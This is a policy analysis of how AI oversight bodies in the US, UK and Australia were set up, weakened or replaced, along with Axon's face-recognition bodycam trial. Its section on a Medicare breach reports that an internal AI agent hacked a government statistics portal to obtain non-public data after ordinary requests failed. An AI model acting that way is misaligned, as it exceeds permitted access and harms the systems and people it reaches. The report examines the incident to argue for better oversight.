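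The council's mandate is narrower than the old board's, however, and covers a limited number of early-stage products each year. The old board could not examine everything either, but it chose its own priorities, and Axon had promised to bring it any new product with substantial ethical risks. In 2023 The Markup could find neither public reports nor operating principles for the council on Axon's website. Axon has since published a year-end report on the council's work in 2023. It still presented the council as an independent adviser in October 2026, although The Markup had found that a company executive vice president led it.

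### The return to face recognition

On 3 December 2025, police in Edmonton, Canada, became the first force in the world to test Axon body cameras with face recognition, according to Edmonton Police Service's *Police begin Proof of Concept testing of Facial Recognition* (2025). Up to 50 officers took part. The software compared faces with a watch list of 6,341 people whom the police had flagged as, for example, violent or armed, and a second list of 724 people with serious warrants, the Associated Press reported in an article carried by Sentinel Colorado. Officers on patrol received no alerts, and trained staff reviewed possible matches later.

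The trial closely resembles the "most wanted" use the board considered in 2019, although the board had imagined a small group of people rather than about 7,000. Smith called the trial early-stage field research rather than a product launch. He said that Axon had continued laboratory work since 2019 and that the technology had become much more accurate. Axon acknowledged that distance, lighting and camera angle could still reduce accuracy more for people with darker skin.

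The board had expected to reconsider its 2019 advice as the technology improved, so Axon's return to the subject did not in itself contradict that advice. But the board had set conditions, including equal performance across racial groups, and had meant to judge for itself whether Axon met them. "They found an agency willing to go ahead and they're just going ahead," Friedman told the Associated Press. He said that Axon should publish its evaluations, and that neither police nor vendors should make this decision without local legislators.

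Ryan Calo, another of the nine who resigned, had argued in 2023 that ethics needs law to back it up. Alberta, Edmonton's province, has a privacy law and a commissioner, Diane McLeod, to oversee it. The police sent McLeod their privacy assessment on 2 December, the day before the trial began, and the cameras were running before she had finished her review. McLeod said the law made no exception for pilots, while the police said they did not need her approval at the trial stage, according to Biometric Update's *Edmonton police failed to get approval for FRT trial*.

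Documents described in CBC News' *Edmonton police emails, documents provide new information* (2026) later revealed a system outage classed as a "critical fault" and a possible extension of the trial. Kate Robertson, a researcher at the University of Toronto's Citizen Lab, said the trial was probably the riskiest algorithmic surveillance programme she had seen in Canada, according to the lab's *Edmonton Police Trial AI Facial Recognition Bodycams* (2026).

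Axon (2026) did not list face recognition among the features of its newest camera, the Body 5, when it announced the camera in October. The Body 5 has 25 times the AI processing power of earlier models, and its battery lasts 20 per cent longer than the previous generation's. In 2019 the board had pointed out that limited battery life made continuous face scanning impossible, so an officer would have to start each search. Designers could then require a spoken justification or a supervisor's approval. As cameras improve, that opportunity may disappear unless Axon or a legislature decides to keep it.

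## The UK's Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation

Google could close its council and Axon could bypass its board because no law prevented it. In 2018 the British government promised legal protection to a new oversight body, the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation (CDEI), but never provided it. The centre spent about five years inside government departments and published a good deal of work before its advisory board closed on 9 September 2023.

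### The promise of a statutory footing

The centre's job was to advise ministers on how to govern the use of data and AI. When the UK government opened a consultation on the plan in June 2018, it said it would seek a statutory footing for the centre "as soon as possible", and that this would be critical to the centre's independence and authority.

Over 100 organisations and individuals responded. Support for a statutory footing was strong, though many wanted a trial period first. Respondents generally agreed that the centre should not become a regulator, and some suggested giving it a legal power to request information.

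The Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport (DCMS) replied that November in *Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation* (2018), which repeated the commitment more cautiously. Ministers would act "at the earliest appropriate opportunity", if they could get the necessary approvals and parliamentary time. Until then the centre would be an advisory committee of the department, staffed by civil servants, and its chair would have to agree each year's work programme with the Secretary of State. In return, the government would respond to substantive recommendations within six months, and the Secretary of State would lay an annual report from the centre before Parliament.

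Margot James, the digital minister, was less guarded in the House of Commons on 20 November, saying that the centre would become fully independent and would get its statutory footing "as soon as parliamentary time is available", according to UK Parliament's *Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation* (2018). Liam Byrne, speaking for the Labour opposition, had just complained that it lacked a statutory basis for its independence or its focus.

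Even the promised version of the centre would have been fairly weak. DCMS described it as a future "statutory advisory body", so an act of Parliament would have made it harder to abolish and might have given it a right to information, but nobody would have had to follow its advice.

### How the promise faded

The centre's first chair was Roger Taylor, the founder of a healthcare data company. His board included a former chair of the communications regulator Ofcom, the Bishop of Oxford, and Luciano Floridi, a philosopher who also joined Google's short-lived council. In February 2019 Taylor told a parliamentary committee that a shortage of legislative time would delay the centre's statutory footing until 2020 at the earliest, as Research Professional News (2019) reported.

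That July the board discussed the question with a DCMS official, according to CDEI's *Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation Minutes* (2019). Members wanted to use an early bill rather than wait for a better one. The official said the department would first need a detailed proposal covering the centre's remit and powers. Members agreed the centre should demonstrate its impact in the meantime to strengthen the case.

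The centre had to win independence from ministers by impressing them, which put it in an awkward position. CDEI minutes show that by May 2020 the board was discussing how the centre could contribute to national priorities such as economic recovery from the pandemic and a successful exit from the EU. At the same meeting, members discussed the balance between independence and closeness to government.

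In February 2020 the Committee on Standards in Public Life, which advises the government on ethical standards, backed the plan for the centre to look for gaps in AI regulation. It urged ministers to clarify the centre's purpose quickly and then give it an independent statutory footing. DCMS's *Government Response to the Committee on Standards in Public Life’s 2020 Report* (2021) came 15 months later and left the matter open.

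The government had committed to giving the centre statutory status, but its *UK National Data Strategy consultation*, which ran until December 2020, asked how that change would help the centre do its job. It also proposed that the centre take on monitoring AI, working in partnership with other organisations, and testing possible interventions. In September 2020 the centre's board members agreed to pursue independence "in the medium term", according to CDEI minutes, and in November they told officials that the data strategy had largely left out ethics. In January 2021, while outside consultants were reviewing the centre's role for DCMS, some members again argued for a statutory body, perhaps one answerable to Parliament, according to CDEI minutes.

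On 10 September 2021, the minister for media and data said in a written statement, *Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation* (Whittingdale, 2021), that the government was not planning to put the centre on a statutory footing "at this time". He called its status as an expert committee "adequate". The centre would no longer report to Parliament separately from DCMS, and its main role would now be "operationalising government's data and AI policy".

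Whittingdale presented the decision on status as a consequence of the new role, which is reasonable because a team that carries out government policy has little need of independence from the government. But ministers had chosen the new role themselves, and it was very different from that of the independent authority James had described to MPs three years earlier.

The people involved blamed inattention more than hostility. In *Reflections from Roger Taylor, outgoing Chair of the Centre for Data Ethics*, Taylor (2021) wrote that the UK had lost ground in AI governance while attention was on a pandemic, a change of government and Brexit. A former senior official gave a similar account in The Record's *British government quietly sacks entire board of independent AI advisers*. The official said staff had assumed at the start that the centre would move out of government, but by the time it had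 its fourth prime minister and seventh secretary of state, ministers "weren't invested in what we were doing". Each new minister inherited a predecessor's promise, and keeping it would have taken parliamentary time and reduced ministers' control.

The move towards practical work also had support inside the centre. Taylor's first piece of advice to his successors was that "the delivery is the policy", meaning that principles for governing AI are worth little until somebody makes them work in a particular setting. The new role was therefore more than a way to restrain the centre's criticism, although it did leave the centre less room to criticise.

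### A second board with fewer powers

The new board first met in October 2021. The previous board had signed off the centre's reports before publication, and in 2020 staff had asked it to approve how they would handle an underspend. The new terms of reference, in CDEI's *Advisory board of the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation* (2021), gave members no responsibility for the budget or for the final sign-off of publications. Members were to contribute expertise, find partners and raise the centre's profile. If they disagreed with the centre's executives, a senior DCMS official would settle the dispute, and the Secretary of State could step in if necessary.

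The second board never had a permanent chair. Edwina Dunn, a data entrepreneur from the first board, served as interim chair while DCMS looked for someone else. She left in January 2023, and Neil Lawrence, a professor of machine learning at Cambridge, became the next interim chair. In *Reflections from the CDEI Advisory Board*, Dunn (2023) described with some pride how the centre had gone from writing policy reviews to being "a key part of DCMS". Within weeks the centre had moved again, into the new Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT).

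### What the centre produced

The centre easily passes the test of having published findings. Its two largest early projects were reviews of online targeting (the use of personal data to decide what people see online) and of bias in decisions made with algorithms. It also published a ranking of AI risks and opportunities called the AI Barometer, surveyed public attitudes, and worked with the police and the recruitment industry on governing their use of data.

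The government was slow to answer the big reviews. According to CDEI minutes, the centre planned to publish the targeting review in the first week of February 2020, and board members were still looking at a draft of the government's response in May 2021, at the first board's last meeting. They thought the draft was positive, but the six-month deadline for responding had long passed. The board could not enforce the deadline because it was only a promise in a policy document.

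The partnership work had a similar weakness. In November 2020, board members discussed whether the centre should sometimes advise a partner to halt a project, and asked for stronger recommendations in a report for Bristol City Council, according to CDEI minutes. But a council or police force could ignore advice it disliked, and had no duty to work with the centre in the first place.

The clearest example is the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard, which the centre developed with the Cabinet Office and released in November 2021. The standard gives public bodies a common format for publishing how and why they use an algorithmic tool. It covers tools that deal directly with the public or significantly influence decisions affecting the public. A resident could in principle look up whether software had influenced the decision in their case.

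Filling in the records was voluntary, so in March 2023 board members urged the centre to use government procurement to get more public bodies to take part, according to CDEI minutes. One member later told The Record anonymously that central government had not adopted the standard widely, and was "surprised and disappointed" that ministers had not promoted it in their AI white paper that March.

### Why the board closed

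The board met for the last time on 5 September 2023. According to CDEI minutes, members worried that work on the government's forthcoming AI Safety Summit and its Frontier AI Taskforce was drawing staff away from algorithmic transparency. They also asked how the centre would keep its support when the department had competing AI priorities. Whittingdale, the minister who had ruled out the statutory footing two years earlier, came to thank them.

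The board closed four days later without a public announcement. The Record, which broke the story, noted that the department had updated the board's webpage without alerting subscribers. The Bishop of Oxford then asked the government about the board's status (Church in Parliament, *Bishop of Oxford asks about Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation*, 2023). Viscount Camrose, a DSIT minister, answered that members' fixed terms ended in September 2023 and that the centre would now draw on a broader pool of expertise from across the department. A department source said members had served their full terms and engaged positively with the changes, according to Computing's *UK government disbands independent AI and data ethics advisory board* (2023).

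Camrose described the terms accurately. Members had two-year appointments that began in autumn 2021, and when Lawrence became interim chair in January 2023, the centre said he would serve until September. Nobody lost their seat early, so The Record's word "sacks" is too strong.

But the board did not have to end when its members' terms did. The terms of reference allowed a one-year extension. The first board's two-year appointments began on 26 November 2018, according to Diversity UK's *New board for Centre for Data Ethics*, yet that board sat until May 2021, and ministers then recruited a new one. In 2023 they neither extended the terms nor recruited new members. The anonymous member had expected the board to continue and learned only around August that it would not. Lawrence said nobody had discussed the decision with him beforehand. Even in the centre's official farewell, CDEI's *Championing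 responsible innovation* (2023), the law professor Marion Oswald wrote of "the disbanding of the Advisory Board".

The department's other reason was that it wanted to take advice "beyond a formal Board structure". That is hard to reconcile with the government's decision, at about the same time, to appoint a formal advisory board for the Frontier AI Taskforce, which became the AI Safety Institute weeks later. The government still saw a use for expert boards, but now wanted one to advise on the risks of the most advanced models, whereas the CDEI board had concentrated on tools already in use, such as software for predicting welfare fraud.

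Lawrence told The Record that he had "strong suspicions" about the closure, but the article does not explain them. A change in priorities explains the closure better than ministers punishing the board for criticism, for which there is little evidence. At their last meeting, members objected to the framing of the AI Safety Summit, but by then they already knew that the board was ending.

### The AI Council closed the same way

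The UK's AI Council was another non-statutory committee, and Lawrence sat on it too, according to the *AI Council* page. The government had set it up to provide leadership for the AI industry and momentum for an industrial strategy deal, so ministers had little reason to fear it as a critic. Yet it also stopped meeting. Its final meeting was on 21 June 2023, the day after the CDEI board's second-to-last one.

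In both cases the government ended the group but kept access to the experts. This may work just as well for a department that wants technical help, and it is certainly more flexible, but it is worse for oversight. The CDEI board had members appointed through the public appointments process, and it published minutes where outsiders could read its objections. When officials consult one expert at a time, they choose both the expert and the question, and the public may never learn the answer.

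### The Responsible Technology Adoption Unit

The centre continued after its board closed, and in February 2024 the government renamed it the Responsible Technology Adoption Unit. According to DSIT's *Department for Science, Innovation & Technology input to the Committee on Standards* (2024), the new name better reflected its main role of developing tools and techniques that help organisations adopt AI responsibly. The job of finding gaps in regulation, which the standards committee had wanted the centre to do, went to other teams in the department.

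Some of the centre's projects continued after the change. The unit kept running the Fairness Innovation Challenge, a competition to fund ways of tackling bias in AI systems. In 2023, the centre had begun developing AI Management Essentials, a minimum standard for companies selling AI products. DSIT planned to launch the standard and consult on making it compulsory for public sector suppliers.

The transparency standard did best. In February 2024, five months after the board closed, the government announced that every government department would have to use it, with the wider public sector to follow over time. The board had spent its last months asking for stronger measures to get public bodies to take part, so this was a success for its advice, although ministers made the decision and the board had no power to compel it. The requirement is government policy rather than law, so a later government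 could drop it as easily as this one dropped the promise of a statutory footing.

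## Australia's AI Advisory Body and the bodies that replaced it

Unlike Britain's Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation, which had a working board for most of its five years, Australia's AI Advisory Body never had any members. The Australian government announced it, budgeted for it and spent months choosing candidates, then cancelled it in August 2025. The government has since set up an AI Safety Institute and an Office of AI, and has announced a regulator that could penalise AI companies.

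### Twelve nominees and no appointments

Ed Husic, then industry minister, announced the advisory body in 2024, along with an interim expert panel to guide the government's planned AI rules. The 2024 federal budget included the body in a A$21.6 million package that also covered the National AI Centre, which helps businesses adopt AI, so the total does not show how much the advisory body would have received.

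Most of what the public knows about the body's end comes from documents that the Senate ordered the government to release. Information Age, the magazine of the Australian Computer Society, reported that 275 people applied and the industry department shortlisted 12. By February 2025 Husic had contacted the 12 to ask for documentation, but they then heard nothing for six months.

Tim Ayres replaced Husic in May, after a federal election. In August an official asked Ayres's office for permission to tell all the applicants that the body would not go ahead. A policy adviser agreed to notify the 12 nominees but not the other 263, whose enquiries the department could handle "on a case-by-case basis".

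Officials also received prepared answers in case nominees asked questions. They were to say that the government had considered the appointments "in light of the rapidly evolving landscape of AI", and to attribute the 15 months since the announcement to a rigorous selection process. Neither answer explains much, because a government needs expert advice sooner if AI is changing quickly, and the department had its 12 names by February. Apart from any remaining background checks, careful selection can account for little of the silence after that.

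The department spent A$188,337 on the selection, including advertising, due diligence and independent probity advice. That was less than 1 per cent of the package, so little money was wasted. The lost time probably mattered more, because for 15 months the government could say that an expert body was on its way.

### From guardrails to existing laws

A change of policy is a more likely reason for the Australian body's collapse than a dispute over members like the one that brought down Google's council. Under Husic, the government had been working on mandatory guardrails (legal requirements such as testing and human oversight) for AI in high-risk settings, and was considering a separate AI act. The Productivity Commission, the government's independent economic adviser, urged it to pause that work and to pass new AI laws only as a "last resort". The commission estimated that AI could add A$116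 billion to the economy over a decade. The government dropped the guardrails, and its National AI Plan of December 2025 relied mainly on existing laws.

A government that is not planning new rules has less need for a group to advise on them. However, the evidence for this explanation is mostly timing, and the lighter approach also needed expert advice, because if new laws are a last resort, someone has to work out where existing laws fail.

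The government argued for the lighter approach on 1 April 2026, in a reply to a Senate committee that had finished its inquiry 16 months earlier. The Australian Government (2026) compared AI to electricity and the internet, which are also used in every part of the economy. It argued that Australia already had laws on privacy, consumer protection, online safety, workplaces and discrimination, and agencies to apply them. For example, the eSafety Commissioner enforces the Online Safety Act, and the Therapeutic Goods Administration oversees AI in medical devices.

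This approach has considerable advantages. A medical regulator understands a faulty diagnostic tool better than a new AI agency would. It already has the legal powers, staff and budget that newly announced bodies often wait years for.

The approach works less well for a general-purpose model that causes harm before anyone has put it to a particular use. Neither a medical regulator nor a privacy regulator has reason to examine such a model. Coordinating so many organisations is also slow. The industry department consulted 21 other departments and agencies on the reply to the Senate committee alone. The government gave its new AI Safety Institute the job of watching for gaps between them.

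### The AI Safety Institute

The government planned to announce the AI Safety Institute on 25 November 2025, a week before the National AI Plan, according to *Establishing the Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute* (2025), a set of ministerial briefs from the Department of Industry, Science and Resources released under freedom of information law. A government spokesperson later said that "a more dynamic and responsive approach" had replaced the advisory body. The institute would do its own testing and monitoring of AI, so the government would not depend solely on outside experts.

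Unlike the body it replaced, the institute is a branch of the industry department staffed by public servants. It has A$29.8 million over four years and A$7.9 million a year after that. One of its four teams tracks emerging risks, another evaluates advanced models, and the other two advise and work with government agencies and regulators. According to a February 2026 brief to ministers, the institute was not an enforcement body and had "no statutory powers". Its findings were to reach industry and the public mainly through the National AI Centre.

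Public servants can see confidential government information more easily, but outside experts are usually freer to disagree with a minister in public. The National AI Centre is also a slightly awkward choice as the main channel, because its task is to help businesses benefit from AI, which gives it some reason to present worrying findings gently.

Like the advisory body, the institute was announced before most of the work of setting it up was done. The department was due to form a project board and write an establishment plan in the week of the announcement. But some of the institute's functions already existed inside the department, and this time recruitment led to appointments. By mid-July 2026 Kate Conroy, a philosopher and air force reservist, was head of the institute. Fraser (2026) described her appointment as recent.

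The November brief had promised in-house testing of frontier models by 30 April 2026. The institute mentions in-house technical specialists on its website, but not whether testing began on time. Weatherall (2026), a law professor, described two early projects in *Australia's government has woken up to the risks of AI*. One, with the Gradient Institute, concerns the risks that arise when AI agents (systems that plan and act with little supervision) interact with each other. The other, with the national science agency CSIRO, is about making AI systems act in line with their users' goals and values.

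The *About us* page of Australia's AI Safety Institute also lists memorandums of understanding with frontier AI laboratories and several joint tests with other countries' institutes. The tests covered how AI performs in different languages, and whether agents leak data or help with fraud. Some of this output may be older than the institute, because the page attributes the tests to "Australia", which was already working with the international network of safety institutes before its own institute opened.

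The institute has a founding decision, people and money, so it passes the first three tests of operation. Its access to models is harder to judge because memorandums of understanding are voluntary, and a company that signs one can usually stop cooperating. The official documents describe no case in which a company delayed or changed a model because of the institute's work.

Weatherall doubted that the budget was large enough. It comes to about A$7.5 million a year, while Singapore spends around A$11 million a year on its institute and Canada has allocated about A$50 million over five years. Britain, whose institute served as a model, set aside around A$460 million in its 2025 spending review. Australia can share the cost of testing with these countries, so it doesn't need to match Britain's budget. But the government has since proposed using the institute's findings to decide whether a company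 has broken the law, and for that the institute would need more staff of its own.

### The Office of AI

On 15 July 2026, three and a half months after the reply to the Senate committee, Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announced that Australia would legislate national standards for AI. Information Age's *Govt to introduce AI data centre laws in policy pivot* reported that the standards would cover data centres' energy use and payment for Australian creatives whose work AI companies use. A new Office of AI would draft the standards, and Albanese expected a bill in early 2027. The Prime Minister of Australia's *AI in Australia's interests* quoted Ayres, whose office had handled the end of the advisory body, as saying the standards would put AI investments "on Australia's terms".

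The Office of AI is part of the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet. Baker McKenzie's *Australia charts a new course on AI regulation and policy* (2026) describes its job as coordinating the design of the standards and bringing together AI work from across government. Its position in that department probably lets it settle disagreements between ministries more easily than a branch of the industry department could. But it writes policy for the government and doesn't examine companies.

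The government also continued to spread responsibility across ministers. According to a joint ministerial release from the Attorney-General's Department that month, the communications minister would lead work on a digital duty of care, which would require companies to design their services for safety. The attorney-general would remain responsible for privacy reform, and the employment minister would take on AI safety at work.

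### The Medicare breach

By the time Albanese gave his July speech, an AI agent had broken into a government website, but nobody in the government knew. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the events from almost 100 pages of emails and text messages, which the government tabled in parliament after a request from Senator Fatima Payman.

Early on 19 June, Australian time, an internal OpenAI agent was researching medical spending. It lacked the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models. After failing to get non-public data from the national health statistics agency, it hacked into a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, and retrieved public and non-public data. OpenAI later told the government it had found no evidence of access to patient records or personal information. Albanese called the direct consequences minor but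 said a similar incident elsewhere could be more serious.

The prime minister's office and the AI Safety Institute learned of the breach about three months after it happened and nine days after OpenAI reported it. OpenAI's security team had documented the breach by 12 August, 54 days after it happened, following a review of billions of agent runs. The company reported it 29 days later, in an email to an address for tip-offs from the public. Staff at Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, first noticed the email almost 36 hours after it was sent and confirmed the vulnerability on 15 September.

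These delays have different remedies. A legal duty to report incidents quickly could have removed most of the 29 days. The government was responsible for the nine days, and a single office for receiving such reports might have shortened them. The longest delay came before OpenAI had documented what its agent had done. To shorten it, the company would have had to monitor its agents more closely, because a reporting deadline that starts when a company discovers an incident would not have helped.

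The breach also tested the government's reliance on existing laws. According to ABC News' *Australia to launch AI safety regulator after OpenAI's breach* (2026), it was unclear whether the breach had broken any Australian law. OpenAI apologised for the breach and its slow response.

The government ordered a rapid review. The Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet's *Terms of Reference*, published on 24 September, covered reporting requirements, the handling of incidents within government, AI companies' obligations, and whether existing offences and penalties were adequate. The department led the review with several agencies, including Services Australia and the AI Safety Institute. These agencies knew the facts best, but some were reviewing their own performance.

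In November the government published the review's 18 recommendations but withheld the report itself. Albanese suggested this was for national security reasons. Richard Marles, the deputy prime minister, said the report showed that Australia had "really good cybersecurity protections in place right now". Without the report, outsiders cannot check whether he described it fairly.

### The planned regulator

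On 10 November 2026 Albanese announced a regulator for frontier AI companies operating in Australia. Xinhua's *Australia to introduce mandatory safeguards for AI developers* (2026) reported that companies would have to allow independent evaluation of their models, keep security controls in place throughout development and deployment, and quickly report incidents to the government. The regulator could impose significant penalties on companies that did not comply. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reported that the AI Safety Institute would carry out the evaluations.

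The proposal would be much stronger than any arrangement Australia had announced before. Companies now give the institute access by agreement, but under the proposal they would have to accept evaluation or face a penalty. The regulator would also be established by law.

The Medicare breach only partly explains the regulator. The Associated Press article carried by ABC News described the regulator as a response to the breach, and the duty to report incidents rapidly matches Albanese's complaint that OpenAI had taken too long. But the government was already tightening its approach before it learned of the breach, according to The Straits Times' *Australia steps up response to AI after OpenAI bot breaches health system* (2026), as the July plan for legislation also shows. The government might have created a regulator anyway, since somebody would have had to enforce the new standards.

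The breach seems to have strengthened the plans and changed their emphasis. Reports of the July speech were largely about data centres and creative work, whereas the November announcement focused on the safety and security of frontier models. Even an incident that does little damage can have this effect, because it gives ministers a concrete example and makes inaction harder to defend, and in this case the government itself had been breached.

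An incident helps much less with the work that follows an announcement. The regulator does not yet exist in law. The government planned to introduce legislation in 2027 but had not set a date on the day of the announcement, according to EconoTimes' *Australia Plans Six Safety Duties for Frontier AI Firms Seeking to Operate* (2026). It also had not given details of the penalties. News reports of the announcement mentioned no budget, head or start date. On the six tests of operation, the planned regulator is behind even the advisory body, which had a shortlist and was included in a budget.

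The government accepted all 18 recommendations, but at least two of them commit it only to considering a change. The third, as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026), is that the government should "consider mandatory, time-bound AI safety reporting". The government could do so and still decide against it. Another asks agencies to consider options for reforming the criminal law, including a "failure to prevent" offence for companies that do not take reasonable steps to stop their models from doing harm. The published recommendations create no new duty, as EconoTimes' *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks* (2026) noted. The commitment to mandatory reporting comes from Albanese's separate announcement and depends on the bill.

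Public attention may also have moved on by the time parliament votes, and the promised legislation may never come, as happened with Britain's data ethics centre. Australia has a better precedent in its eSafety Commissioner, created in 2015. Since December 2025 the commissioner has enforced a ban on under-16s holding accounts on popular social media platforms. Australia has already set up a technology regulator with real legal powers and used it on foreign companies, which is a good reason to expect that an AI regulator will eventually open.

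Whether it would work is harder to predict. Anyone can open a social media app and see whether it lets children in, but the agent that entered the Medicare portal was an internal model that the public could not use. The Australian government knows about the breach because OpenAI searched its own records and reported what it found. An Australian regulator would depend on the same kind of search unless it could see for itself what happens inside a foreign laboratory. Heavy penalties could make companies report incidents more promptly, but could also make them less eager to look for incidents unless the law requires them to search and somebody checks that they do.

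Such checks need skilled people, and Australia would compete for them with the companies it wants to regulate. The Australian Computer Society asked the government to set capability requirements for those who test high-risk models and investigate incidents. "Where are those people in the plan?" asked its chief executive, Prins Ralson. Whether Australia has them will depend largely on the AI Safety Institute, whose budget was set when the government said the institute would only advise and had no plans for a regulator.

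## US federal AI bodies created by executive action

The Biden administration set up several federal AI bodies by presidential order or by a department's own decision. This was much faster than waiting for legislation, as Australia's regulator must, but it also meant the next administration could close them without a vote in Congress.

President Joe Biden signed an executive order on AI in October 2023 that gave departments a long list of tasks. President Donald Trump revoked it on 20 January 2025, the day he took office. Three days later he signed his own order, reproduced in CounselStack's *FEDERAL · 15 U.S.C. · Chapter 119*, against policies that "act as barriers to American AI innovation". It required officials to review what agencies had done under Biden's order and to suspend, revise or rescind anything that conflicted with the new policy.

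Revoking an executive order does not automatically close the bodies that departments set up under it. The department loses its instruction to run the body, and the new department head can keep, change or end it. Three bodies from the Biden years had very different outcomes.

### The AI Safety and Security Board

The Department of Homeland Security announced its AI Safety and Security Board on 26 April 2024. The 22 members were to advise the department on AI in critical infrastructure, such as power grids and water systems. They included the chief executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft, Nvidia and Google's parent company Alphabet, as well as civil rights leaders, academics and elected officials.

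The board met, and in November 2024 the department published a voluntary framework it had developed with the members. The framework covered what cloud providers, AI developers and infrastructure operators should each do to make AI safe. Some of the members were in effect helping to write advice for their own companies, so the framework is weak evidence on the sixth test.

On 20 January 2025 the department's acting head dismissed all members of its advisory committees, citing misuse of resources. The AI board had existed for about nine months. The memo probably wasn't aimed at AI, because it also removed the members of a board investigating a Chinese hack of American phone companies. A body that depends on a department's decision can therefore be eliminated as part of a broader cut, without anyone having to argue that its work was bad or finished.

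### The Chief AI Officers Council

The Chief AI Officers Council deals with the government's own use of AI and has no authority over companies. The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that oversees agency spending and management, convened it in 2024 under Biden's executive order.

After Trump revoked the order, outsiders could not tell whether the council still existed. In July 2025 the White House published an AI Action Plan that recommended formalising it as the main place for agencies to coordinate their adoption of AI. The government technology site MeriTalk then searched for information on the council's membership and functions but found none, and OMB did not answer its question about the council's status.

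*From governance to execution in federal AI policy* (Denford, Dawson and Desouza, 2026) reports that the council had nine members by June 2026, compared with 17 under Biden. It describes the Biden approach as "governance-led adoption", in which agencies could use AI once they had safeguards for uses that affected people's rights or safety. The Trump administration kept some of those safeguards but wants agencies to adopt AI quickly. An official who thinks a system is unsafe probably has a harder job under Trump's approach, because colleagues expect reviews to facilitate deployment.

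Denford and colleagues also report that 89 per cent of Trump's members came from a previous job in government, compared with 19 per cent of Biden's. However, they classified Biden's members by the job they held before joining the council and Trump's by their current job. Nearly everyone on a council of federal officials currently works for the government, so this difference in method may explain most of the gap. The two administrations' policy documents are better evidence that the council's purpose changed.

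### From AI Safety Institute to CAISI

Unlike the council, whose purpose changed, the US AI Safety Institute has kept much of its work under a new name. The Commerce Department created the institute in November 2023 at Biden's direction. It is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the government's measurement and standards agency. In June 2025 the Trump administration renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, or CAISI (Mitchell, 2026, *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher*). Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said that people had used censorship and regulation "under the guise of national security", and that such standards would no longer limit innovators.

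The new mandate changed less than Lutnick's language suggested. CAISI was still supposed to test models for dangers in cybersecurity, biology and chemical weapons. It was also supposed to assess foreign AI systems and guard American technology against burdensome regulation abroad. That last task is odd for an evaluator, since it involves defending the companies whose models it tests.

CAISI's budget remained about the same as the institute's. Congress appropriated up to $10 million for CAISI in fiscal year 2026, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) reported that this is about one-eighth of what CAISI's British counterpart receives each year.

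The centre gained more access to companies' models after the renaming. OpenAI and Anthropic had agreed in August 2024 to let the institute test their models before and after release. In May 2026 CAISI expanded its testing to Google, Microsoft and Elon Musk's xAI, and its director at the time, Chris Fall, said the new agreements would help it "scale our work in the public interest", according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). That same month the Commerce Department removed the section of its website about these agreements and gave no reason, according to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*. The removal did not cancel the agreements, but it made it harder for outsiders to know what the companies have promised.

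The published evaluations changed more. In late 2024 the institute and its British counterpart published tests of two American models, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1. The centre's best-known evaluations since the renaming have been of Chinese models. The first, described in NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, found that DeepSeek's models lagged behind American ones in performance, cost, security and adoption. Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation* reported that an April 2026 test put DeepSeek's V4 Pro about eight months behind the best American models.

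CAISI's reports can help companies and agencies decide whether to use a Chinese model, even though an American agency has an obvious interest in finding that Chinese models are worse. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) concluded that the model was probably the most capable open-weight model (one that anyone can download and run) when it was released in June. Its hacking abilities were similar to those of Opus 4.6, which Anthropic had released only four months earlier.

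But these evaluations accomplish little as oversight. CAISI published its GLM-5.2 assessment on 8 July, three weeks after the model came out, and had no power over the Chinese developer. It has the best chance of influencing American companies, but the public has learned much less about their models.

### A director for four days and a halt to public reports

The most damaging changes came in 2026, almost a year after the renaming. Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, became the centre's director in April, but the White House had him removed after four days. Transformer attributes this partly to the administration's dislike of Anthropic. *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director* (Bennet, 2026) reports that Burns's successor, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months. Arvind Raman, the head of NIST, has since also served as acting director.

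On 2 June Trump signed an order on the security of advanced AI. It asks leading developers to give the government access to their models up to 30 days before other trusted partners get them, the defence news site SOFX reported. Companies can refuse. The National Security Agency (NSA), the government's electronic intelligence service, runs classified tests to decide which models are dangerous enough for the order to cover. The order also provides for a clearinghouse to find and fix software flaws. The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* sets deadlines of 30 and 60 days for supporting work on grants and hiring.

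A week later the *Wall Street Journal* reported that officials had directed CAISI to pause its public reports while the government implemented the order. Gizmodo's summary of the story, *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, described a fight inside the White House over who would review powerful models and how much the public would see. Some secrecy is reasonable, because a detailed account of how a model breaks into computer systems could help attackers, and a company may share more with testers who will not publish everything. But a pause on all reports would also hide results that carry no such risk, including evidence that a company's safeguards are poor.

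Some assessments still appeared during the pause. The GLM-5.2 assessment came out a month after the *Journal*'s story. Later in July CAISI published *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). This joint study with the British institute examined a model from the Chinese company Moonshot. Officials may have made exceptions for Chinese models, or the original instruction may have been narrower than the *Journal*'s story suggested. By 8 November, however, ABC News reported that the centre had stopped publishing its research.

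Members of Congress objected to the halt. Ted Budd, a Republican senator from North Carolina, wrote to White House officials Michael Kratsios and Sean Cairncross asking them to let the centre publish where possible. In his office's *CAISI Letter* (2026), Budd praised the centre for showing publicly how Chinese models compared with American ones. Senator Budd's office (2026) also argued that publication helps the companies and researchers who develop models and tests. Support for openness therefore extended beyond people who wanted tighter control of AI.

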